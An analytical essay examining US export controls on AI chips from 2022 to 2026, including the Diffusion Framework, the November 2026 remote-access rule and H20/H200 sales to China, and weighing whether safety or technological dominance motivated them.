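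A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. It replaced the old pair of limits with new ones that did not depend on the speed of data exchange. It also introduced *performance density*, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters, so that buyers could not get around the limit by combining many small chips. The new limits for data center chips were as follows:

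| Processing score | Performance density | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | License needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice if the Bureau does not object; no military buyers |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Allowed after notice if the Bureau does not object; no military buyers |

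The A800, with a score of 4,992, now needed a license. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its score was just below the threshold in the third row, and its density was just below the threshold in the fourth. (The US government's later decisions on the H20 and the more powerful H200 also involved bargaining and revenue.) The 2023 rule also extended license requirements to many other countries, mainly to prevent diversion.

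The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted the parts and machines that China needed to make its own AI chips. These included high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. The rule restricted stacks with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which covered every stack then in production. The Bureau said it wanted to slow China's efforts to produce advanced AI chips, which still relied on imported memory.

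The rule targeting China's chip factories adds little evidence about motive, even though it looks like the most aggressive of the three. A ban on chips works only until the rival can make its own, so a government that imposes one is likely to target the rival's factories too, whether it is worried about weapons or wants a technological lead.

### What officials said

The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the 2022 rule, saying that China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, run autonomous weapons, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. In 2023 it put more emphasis on large AI models and on China's goal of surpassing American military capabilities. In 2024 it also mentioned models that could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction.

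Three weeks before the first rules in October 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told a conference on emerging technology that the United States could no longer use a "sliding scale" and stay only a couple of generations ahead. It needed "as large a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) describes those rules as the "technology containment" that he had previewed.

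In April 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied that the controls were aimed at economic advantage (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*). Brotherton-Bunch (2023) reports in *Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen Says U.S. Isn’t Seeking a “Winner Take All”* that she called for a constructive relationship with China and said the United States did not seek to separate the two economies.

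Sullivan's and Yellen's statements can be reconciled, because a lead can be military, technological or economic, and Yellen denied only that the United States wanted an economic advantage. A government that wanted its armed forces to stay ahead of China's could honestly have made all three statements.

Each statement was also written for a particular audience, which for the Bureau was exporters and, potentially, judges. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls on items that could support threatening military programs, spread weapons of mass destruction or undermine human rights, and the Bureau's reasons follow that list closely. A bureau with other motives would have cited the same reasons. It would also have denied that the controls were "protective trade measures", as the Bureau did in 2023, especially after China had filed a trade complaint against them.

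The two motives are hard to separate because, under the law, national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The Bureau's 2024 complaint that China's chip policy harmed American "technology leadership" may reflect a dominance motive or just the statute's wording.

Yellen was trying to calm relations with China, so she had good reason to deny an economic aim whether or not there was one. Her denial is therefore very weak evidence about the motive. Sullivan was addressing Americans interested in technological competition. According to CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, his speech covered investing in research and training scientists as well as protecting technology. An official who mainly feared Chinese weapons might still talk to such an audience about technological leads. Suppose 60% of dominance-minded officials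 would have said what Sullivan said, and 30% of safety-minded ones. Starting from even odds, his speech would then lower the chance that safety was the main motive to one in three.

Sullivan's words deserve some extra weight because he announced a change of policy before it happened. The Bureau later called the 2022 rule consistent with the policy he had described, although it explained that policy by citing military threats and human rights. References to an American lead have also continued since the Biden administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published after a Senate hearing in December 2026, calls preserving an American lead in AI critical.

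### A fixed limit and a growing lead

The 4,800 limit looks like good evidence of a safety motive under the threshold test, because it stayed fixed while American chips improved. The best American chip, made by Nvidia, scored about 15,800 in late 2022 (about three times the limit) and about 36,000 two years later (more than seven times). A relative threshold would have risen. The main revision, in 2023, instead brought some weaker chips under control.

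But the test assumes that a state seeking dominance wants to stay a certain distance ahead. Sullivan rejected that approach, the "sliding scale", in favor of the largest possible lead. A state that wants the largest possible lead would also keep its limit fixed, because each new generation of its own chips would then widen the gap. The fixed limit is therefore evidence against the sliding scale but not against the motive Sullivan described.

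The choice of 4,800 is also weak evidence of motive. It is just below the A100's score, which suggests that officials chose it to block that chip rather than by calculating when a chip becomes dangerous. A government that feared weapons might well have done the same, since nobody had a reliable way to make that calculation. The Bureau also said that it might need to reevaluate its limits, so a later increase could still show that the threshold was relative.

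### Civilian buyers and the military

Before the 2022 rule, the United States tried the narrower approach of restricting only military users. In 2015 it put China's National University of Defense Technology on a list of restricted buyers. The university had used American processors in two supercomputers that US officials believed had a role in nuclear weapons work. By 2021 the list included 27 other Chinese organizations that would face tighter restrictions under the 2022 rule, including supercomputing centers, chip designers and makers of surveillance technology.

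The Bureau's reason for going further was *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and military industries. Under this policy, a seller often cannot tell whether a civilian buyer will pass chips on to the military. If Chinese companies bought 200,000 advanced chips and only 5% reached the military, the military would have 10,000, enough for a powerful supercomputer.

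A better argument for a broad ban is that the military may not need the chips. A civilian company could train a model on its own chips and give the military a copy, which even perfect chip tracking would not prevent.

These arguments make a country-wide ban a reasonable safety measure, but a state that wanted dominance would also choose one, because a Shanghai company that never works for the military is still a competitor. The ban's broad scope is therefore nearly useless as evidence of motive. The argument from diversion could also justify restricting almost any civilian technology, since almost any would help an army a little.

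The Bureau did distinguish between buyers of the weaker controlled chips. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could sell these chips to Chinese civilians after giving the Bureau 25 days' notice, but not to military users. The Bureau evidently thought that screening buyers was enough when the chips posed less risk. This fits a fear of weapons or a desire for a military lead better than it fits a commercial aim, since the permitted buyers included commercial competitors.

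Chinese companies could also use advanced chips remotely by renting time in foreign data centers. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security shared a commenter's concern about this. It asked for advice on further rules, such as requiring providers to check who their customers are, but did not ban the practice. Customer checks address misuse better than they address competition, because a provider can cut off a suspicious customer and keep serving the rest. Still, the request is weak evidence of a safety motive, because asking for comments takes a government little effort.

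American companies faced no comparable ban. Gupta and Reddie describe an order that President Biden issued in October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and cited the dangers of weapons and cyberattacks. It mainly required developers to report on their work, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, while the chip controls on China stayed in force. Treating American companies differently is reasonable if the danger is a hostile army, but a non-expert who wants a chatbot's help to build a weapon could find an American one just as useful. The more the Bureau relied on this second danger, the harder it became to explain the one-sided policy by safety alone.

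The three rules give little support to Amodei's argument that a lead buys time for safety work, because none of them required American developers to slow down or do any such work. Any time gained may also be limited. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

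Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the US government never properly defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Officials warned about "weaponization", which depends on intentions and uses that are hard to measure. Computing power is easier to measure, and governments can inspect and license chips, so it became a stand-in for danger, and limiting it gradually became the objective.

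They argue that without a defined harm, no particular evidence is needed to change the policy, and the debate can shift from threats to industrial advantage. They cite two decisions from 2025. The Commerce Department withdrew a rule on chips for third countries, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and in December the government approved H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. In their view, the government did not have to show in either case that the risk of weapons use had fallen. This shift may be continuing. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US policy as facing a choice between deals with China and stricter enforcement.

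The Bureau stressed different dangers from rule to rule but kept controlling computing power, which gives the argument some support. But its reasons may have changed simply because officials were learning. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rule, and the government would have been negligent to ignore it.

Gupta and Reddie also argue that limits on computing power miss many military uses of AI:

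- **Ukraine's small models.** The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an H200.
- **Zhousidun.** This dataset of Chinese origin serves to train a model that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie treat it as another task-specific system that needs far less than frontier computing power.
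- **Large models on permitted chips.** The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Tencent trained the leading models DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with the export controls.

The Bureau had already answered a similar objection in 2023, when a commenter pointed out that China's military relies mainly on older chips. It conceded that some weapons do, but said that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help to design nuclear and other advanced weapons. Defenders of the controls can add that general-purpose models may be able to search for flaws in software and plan military campaigns, which a small model that recognizes ships cannot do. These general-purpose models take many chips to train and many more to run in large numbers. A control can therefore be worth having even if it does not affect drones, and Gupta and Reddie do not claim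 that computing power is irrelevant.

This is a good reply to the charge that the controls are useless. The examples also tell us little about motive, since a government seeking either safety or dominance would struggle to control small, cheap chips that are already everywhere. But the reply does not address the complaint about drift. If the government has not said what harm would justify the limit, nobody can say what change in the danger should raise or remove it. An observer then cannot judge the government's motive by checking whether the limit changes with the threat.

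Gupta and Reddie want independent evaluators to test AI systems on specific dangerous tasks and different kinds of hardware, and they want the government to adjust its limits based on the results. Observers could then check the limits against those results. This would not completely separate safety motives from dominance motives, because Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponization includes creating "an asymmetric advantage in conflict". Trying to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage is hard to distinguish from trying to keep one's own.

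### Military and economic motives

The details of the three rules distinguish an economic motive from a military one better than they distinguish fear of weapons from the wish for a military lead. The ratings below are judgments about how likely each detail would be if a government had only the motive being rated.

| Detail | Fear of weapons use | Wish for a military lead | Wish for an economic lead |
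| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country-wide ban on the best chips | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Limit stays fixed as chips improve | Likely | Likely | Less likely |
| Civilians can buy weaker chips, the military cannot | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Memory banned on its own but allowed inside weaker chips | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| No way for Chinese companies to earn access through safeguards | Possible | Likely | Likely |

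These details make Yellen's denial of an economic aim more credible. The controls cost American companies sales, and commenters warned the Bureau that these companies often spend their Chinese revenue on the research that keeps them ahead. A government mainly interested in profit would have preferred to let companies keep selling older chips as new ones came out. The 2023 rule also exempted chips not meant for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, as long as they scored below 4,800. Lobbying may explain that exemption, but it is an odd one for a government trying to hold back China's economy.

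The treatment of memory is the main exception. Under the 2024 rule, a Chinese chipmaker could not buy high-bandwidth memory for its own AI chips, but a Chinese AI company could still buy an H20 with the memory already inside. This protected Nvidia from Chinese competition. Safety could also explain the difference, because memory inside a weak chip is hard to reuse, while separate memory could go into a chip of any power. But an economic motive explains it at least as well.

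Only the last row helps much to distinguish fear of weapons from the wish for a military lead. When a factory in China belonged to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security would judge applications to supply it with chipmaking items case by case, considering its customers and compliance plans. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, and the Bureau named no inspections or other safeguards that would change this. It could reply that a Chinese company's promises are worth little if its government can override them. If half of safety-minded governments would have reasoned that way, and 80% of dominance-minded ones would have offered no route to access, the absence of a route shifts even odds of safety versus dominance only to 5:8.

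## US limits on AI chips for third countries, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration set quotas on the AI chips that most of the world could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the quotas that May and introduced a narrower rule in November 2026. US officials said they were mainly worried about diversion, meaning that chips sold to a harmless country might end up in China. They did not accuse most of the affected countries of wanting to hurt anyone.

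In the three-measure model, capping sales to neutral states has a safety gain of 1 and a cost of 2, so a state that cared only about safety would not adopt the cap. But if diversion raises the safety gain to 3, every state adopts it, whatever its motives. A cap is therefore weak evidence of motive when the target country leaks chips, and much stronger evidence when it doesn't.

### Quotas for most of the world

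The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions that sorted countries into three groups.

The first group was 18 allies and partners. Ten were European Union members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could buy the chips without a license if they certified that they would not pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The existing near-ban stayed in place for the second group, which was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The third group, made up of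 all the remaining countries, well over a hundred, got quotas.

The Bureau expressed the quotas as total processing scores. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so a country's quota of 790 million came to about 50,000 H100s. The other limits convert in the same way.

| Who could buy | Total score | Roughly, in H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer placing small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
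| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government promised to protect the chips | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The approved companies, which the Bureau called "validated end users", had to agree to security measures that the US government could verify. They also had to disclose their business ties to governments and armed forces in the embargoed countries. If a company could not vouch for every part of a data center itself, it had to name the other firms involved.

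This route to wider access is the best evidence of a safety motive in the Framework. Under the controls on China, a Chinese company could not get the best chips whatever safeguards it adopted. Under the Framework, a company in India or Poland that secured its data center could eventually hold more than six times its country's ordinary quota, and several companies in the same country could do so.

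### One generation behind

The quotas for approved companies also provide the best evidence of a dominance motive. They rose eightfold in two years, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said they allowed clusters of chips "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what the most advanced models would need. This threshold is explicitly relative, so a company would stay about a year behind however well it guarded its chips.

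The Bureau's safety argument for the delay was that it would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before that generation spread. Surprises are most likely with the newest models, so a cautious government might well want a limit that trails them. But the Bureau fixed the schedule through 2027 in advance. Unless it amended the rule, the quotas would rise on the same dates whatever testers found. A government using the delay mainly for safety would presumably have made each increase depend on the test results.

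The Framework also limited American companies, which would usually suggest a safety motive. An American company with universal approval to build data centers abroad had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the favored countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

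In the three-measure model, though, restricting home firms was evidence of a safety motive because it gave up part of the country's lead. These limits may have reduced American companies' sales, but they kept computing power at home or with close partners, so a government seeking dominance could also favor them.

The Framework also introduced a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Thieves can quickly copy weights and send them anywhere, so the Bureau required a license to send them abroad and set security conditions for storing them in riskier countries. It exempted models whose weights anyone can download and put no new limits on using closed models over the internet. The control therefore guarded against theft rather than misuse by customers. If the weights were stolen, the United States would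 lose both its safeguards and its lead, so either a safety motive or a dominance motive would explain the control.

The Bureau's reasons also reflect both motives. It warned of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and reported that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also said national security requires American leadership in AI, although the law it was applying contains much the same statement.

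### Allies that faced quotas

The Bureau gave two criteria for the favored group: government measures to prevent diversion, and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use AI to advance security and foreign policy interests shared with the United States. A neutral country with perfect customs controls could meet the first criterion but fail the second.

A formal alliance with the United States did not exempt a country from quotas. They applied to 19 NATO members, including Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, and to 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore also faced quotas. The European Commission immediately objected to the rule, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

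Smuggling records do not explain this list, since Portugal isn't known as a route for chips to China. Bargaining explains part of the list, but not Spain or New Zealand. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines, and Taiwan and South Korea make advanced chips, so the United States needed their help to enforce its controls on China and had reason to treat them well.

The best innocent explanation for the quotas is probably that they are easier to enforce. Smugglers can move, and if every country outside a short list has a quota, the Bureau doesn't have to guess where they will go next. Quotas this broad still seem a burdensome way to deal with a risk that differs so much between Portugal and Malaysia.

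### Why the quotas ended

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. Companies had not yet had to comply. The Commerce Department's reasons concerned industry and diplomacy rather than any fall in the risk. Gupta and Reddie criticize those reasons.

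Ending a restriction while the danger remains is weak evidence against a safety motive, because a government may decide that the measure's drawbacks are too great. In the model, with the safety gain at 3, raising the cost from 2 to 4 makes every state drop the cap, even if its motives stay the same. Angry allies could easily raise the cost that much.

Dropping the quotas also doesn't show that the new administration cared less about dominance. Officials who think that American leadership depends on the world buying American chips would expect quotas on neutral states to drive customers toward Chinese chips and shrink the American lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the later rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology".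 ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) One president could therefore impose quotas and the next could promote sales out of the same wish to keep the lead.

Some protection against diversion survived. As *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains, exporters still needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. But a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to the Bureau's 2009 opinion that providing computing power remotely did not fall under its export rules.

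### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap and formally rescinded the Framework. The Bureau announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on publication on November 19.

The first part now requires anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data center, in any country, to get a license if the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total score of 12 million, about 760 H100s, counting linked data centers together. The Bureau will consider applications case by case.

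Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as applying to pending and ongoing chip sales, but under the Bureau's text they apply only to these data centers. Some shipments already in transit had a separate 30-day allowance.

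The second part requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau said present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters do not need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and they report the sale.

The Framework dealt with diversion by limiting how many chips a country could hold. The new rule has no national quotas and is based on who uses the chips and which route they take. A quota limits the damage from smuggling but does little to detect it. A country that bought 50,000 chips and let 10,000 be smuggled to China would still have been within its quota. The new rule provides a more direct check for smuggling, but smugglers can switch to a sixth country that isn't on its list. The Bureau can add countries to the list, and it threatened those that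 tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

The part about customers looks more like a security measure than a commercial one. It applies to customers even when they use data centers in allied countries such as Japan. The Bureau also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for shoppers and posts for social media users, because it thought them less of a threat. That lets large Chinese internet companies keep renting chips for a profitable use. A government trying to hold back China's economy would have little reason to allow this, although one seeking a military lead might. The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same chips can train other models.

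However, the US government had eased sales of Nvidia's H200 to China itself in January 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

### The Megaspeed affair

In October 2025, the *New York Times* reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a computing company based in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around American export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

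Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Associated Press's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that the company called its business "legitimate and lawful" and hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore's government said it had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, including for possible false declarations about buying servers. It suspected Alice Huang of giving inaccurate information about her role but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime.

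The scandal might have prompted the rule by giving officials new information about diversion or by making a strict rule politically easy to pass.

New information seems the weaker explanation. Singapore's investigation was 21 months old, and Megaspeed had publicly denied illicit transfers in December 2025, so officials would already have known of the suspicion. The rule is also 132 pages long, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited", so officials had probably written most of it before the resignation.

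The scandal more likely affected the rule's date, and perhaps some of its contents. Morrison Foerster notes that people expected Congress to scrutinize the administration closely, and that parts of the rule came as a surprise. Johnson describes the Commerce Department as rushing and notes that it issued an "interim final rule", which takes effect without the usual prior consultation. But the Framework was also an interim final rule, so that choice isn't evidence that the scandal had an effect.

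Acting on a political opportunity does not show whether officials were motivated by safety or dominance. An official who had worried about smuggled chips for a year and one who wanted to hold China back would both welcome the chance to act. If each had a 70% chance of using the opportunity, the likelihood ratio would be 1. Drafts from before November 12 would be more informative. If they already listed the same five countries, the scandal was not the reason Singapore was included.

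The press release gives a better clue to how the decision came about. In it, the Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the Bureau's own rule, an odd thing for a regulator to announce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the announcement that he did not care whether Alice Huang was a spy, but wanted to know whether Nvidia had pushed seemingly illicit sales to raise its revenue. Since an economic ministry and a security council worked on the rule together, it is reasonable to assume mixed motives.

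### Do the five countries fit the evidence?

The public evidence of diversion is much stronger for some of the five countries than for others.

| Country | Public evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Malaysia | US prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand; Malaysia is investigating alleged re-exports |
| Singapore | The Megaspeed investigation |
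| Thailand | The same US charges |
| Indonesia | A Chinese AI company reportedly rented Nvidia chips in a data center there, which was legal at the time |
| Brazil | No well-known case |

Some chips do get diverted. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that some of the buyers the United States most wanted to exclude obtained chips anyway. This does not show which country the chips passed through.

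Even without a proven case, Malaysia also has a weakness in enforcement, because it can't stop chips from leaving if it doesn't know who has them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing the chips because his officials lacked the records to enforce the rule. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and other enforcement agencies will help check past shipments.

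The list omits the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the rule covers them separately by restoring older license requirements for groups of countries that include all three. India, by contrast, faced a quota under the Framework but is not one of the five listed countries. In 2024 an Indian drug company reportedly shipped servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Russia, which is under a US arms embargo. One case may not amount to a pattern, but Brazil seems to have no such case.

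Whether a country is a US ally does not explain the list well, since it includes Thailand, a treaty ally, and Brazil, formally a "major non-NATO ally". Still, none of the 18 countries that the Biden administration favored is on it.

Market position fits better, at least for Malaysia, but it doesn't distinguish between the two motives. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centers at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) counts 117 approved projects. Either motive would put Malaysia on the list, because a fast-growing computing center is both a good place to hide diverted chips and a competitor to data centers in the United States.

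The exemption for American buyers reveals more about motive. A German or Japanese company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license for its chips, while an American company building there doesn't. The exemption doesn't depend on how secure the data center is. The Framework had treated companies from the favored countries much more like American ones.

There is a fair safety argument for exempting companies headquartered in the United States, because the US government can question and fine them more easily. But American companies smuggle chips too. For example, a Houston company pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case about sending Nvidia chips to China. Suppose 40% of safety-minded governments and 80% of dominance-minded ones would exempt only their own firms. The exemption would then move even odds between the two motives to 2:1 in favor of dominance.

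Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on December 1 that the United States also wanted chips made in Malaysia by American companies to go only to the United States. He said Malaysia would accept this for American companies but not for Chinese or other foreign ones (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was describing negotiations, not the text of the November rule. If his description is accurate, the condition would also block sales to Japan and Germany, and fear of diversion to China is a poor explanation for that.

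The US response to Malaysia's request for importers' names could be a better test of motive than anything in the rule. Sharing the names would put little burden on the United States and would help Malaysia catch smugglers, so a government worried about diversion should want to do it. Washington may have to protect some companies' confidential information, but it could share the names privately with customs officials, so a flat refusal would be hard to reconcile with a safety motive.

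## US approval of H20 and H200 chip sales to China, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 export controls. Nine months later it agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score. The official reason for restricting the H20 was that it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and nothing made public in those nine months suggests that this danger had shrunk.

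A government that cared only about safety should not have relaxed the restriction. But the decision is also puzzling if the government wanted dominance, since the obvious way to keep a lead is to withhold better chips from the rival.

### From the H20 to the H200

The government told Nvidia about the H20 requirement on April 9, 2025. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of data exchange. The worry about supercomputers had some basis. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes one group's view that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already broken the existing limits on supercomputers. Because of the requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s (Nvidia, 2025).

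In July the government reversed itself, and in August President Trump said that it would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China. Fortune (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies, but that the government had not put it into a regulation. Nvidia warned that any such demand could lead to lawsuits. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Fortune also reported that Nvidia thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The issues were evidently not resolved, because the licenses granted that August brought Nvidia only about $60 million.

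On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, this time with a 25% charge. Four days earlier, a Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced a bill that would have made the Commerce Department refuse all licenses to export advanced chips to China for 30 months, according to TechCrunch's *Department of Commerce may approve Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

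The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, but has faster memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### What China bought and refused

For months, the approval had almost no effect. The first H200 license came in February 2026. Late that month, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia shipped no chips of this generation to China in the quarter to April 26. The United States approved more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses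 widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to the sales. In its August filing, Nvidia said that China had restricted them and that the company had made only a fraction of the shipments its licenses allowed. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue for the quarter.

China then let some chips in, and the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as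 China withholds import approval* (2026).

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25 were $2.4 billion. At $20,000 a chip, which is probably too low a price, that would buy only 120,000 chips.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and the Bureau had just announced its rule on remote access to chips. The halt is weak evidence of American motives because Nvidia stopped the shipments itself and China had already been blocking most of them.

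The number of chips the US allowed is more informative. The Biden administration's planned quotas would ordinarily have let a country such as India buy about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. One Chinese company could now get a license for twice as many chips with the same processing score. It is hard to think of a danger that would justify both limits, although different administrations set them.

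### The conditions, one by one

An applicant for an H200 license, usually the chip's maker, must certify that the sale meets a list of conditions, which serve different motives.

| Condition | Motive it fits best |
| --- | --- |
| No delay to any American customer's order for advanced chips | Dominance |
| No use of factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users | Dominance |
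| China gets no more than 50% of the volume sold to American users | Dominance |
| The buyer screens its customers, and the applicant lists the Chinese and other foreign users who will rent the chips remotely | Safety |
| No military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use | Safety or a military lead |
| Cloud providers do not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips without permission | Safety or a military lead |
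| The applicant describes the physical security at the buyer's site | Safety or a military lead |
| An independent American laboratory tests each shipment's performance | Any motive for having a limit |

The first three conditions do not make an H200 in China less dangerous. An official who worried only about weapons would not mind if an American company had to wait a month for its chips. The conditions put American customers first and leave China with fewer chips, which a government would want if it cared about its lead. The first two also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that AI chips were scarce and American companies waiting for them had good reason to ask the government for priority over Chinese buyers.

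The screening rules are much better evidence of concern about misuse. They cover remote users as well as owners, so a Chinese cloud company cannot simply rent its H200s to a weapons laboratory. The condition on weights addresses the worry that a civilian company could train a model and give the army a copy. Read literally, it would also stop a cloud provider from publishing the weights of a model trained on these chips, since nobody can list in advance everyone who will download them. This may have a commercial effect, because several Chinese companies compete with American ones by publishing weights.

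These conditions also let Chinese companies earn access to chips through safeguards, which the rules of 2022 to 2024 did not. This applies only to older chips, so even a company with excellent security cannot get Blackwell chips this way.

The safety conditions depend heavily on trust. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections in China. Much of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and any power the Chinese government had in 2024 to override a company's promises remained in 2026.

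The testing requirement is a weaker safeguard than its announcement suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said that the tests would verify each product's "performance and security", but the rule only requires the laboratory to confirm specifications such as the processing score and memory bandwidth. This would catch a manufacturer that shipped a better chip than it had declared, though it would not make the chip harder to misuse.

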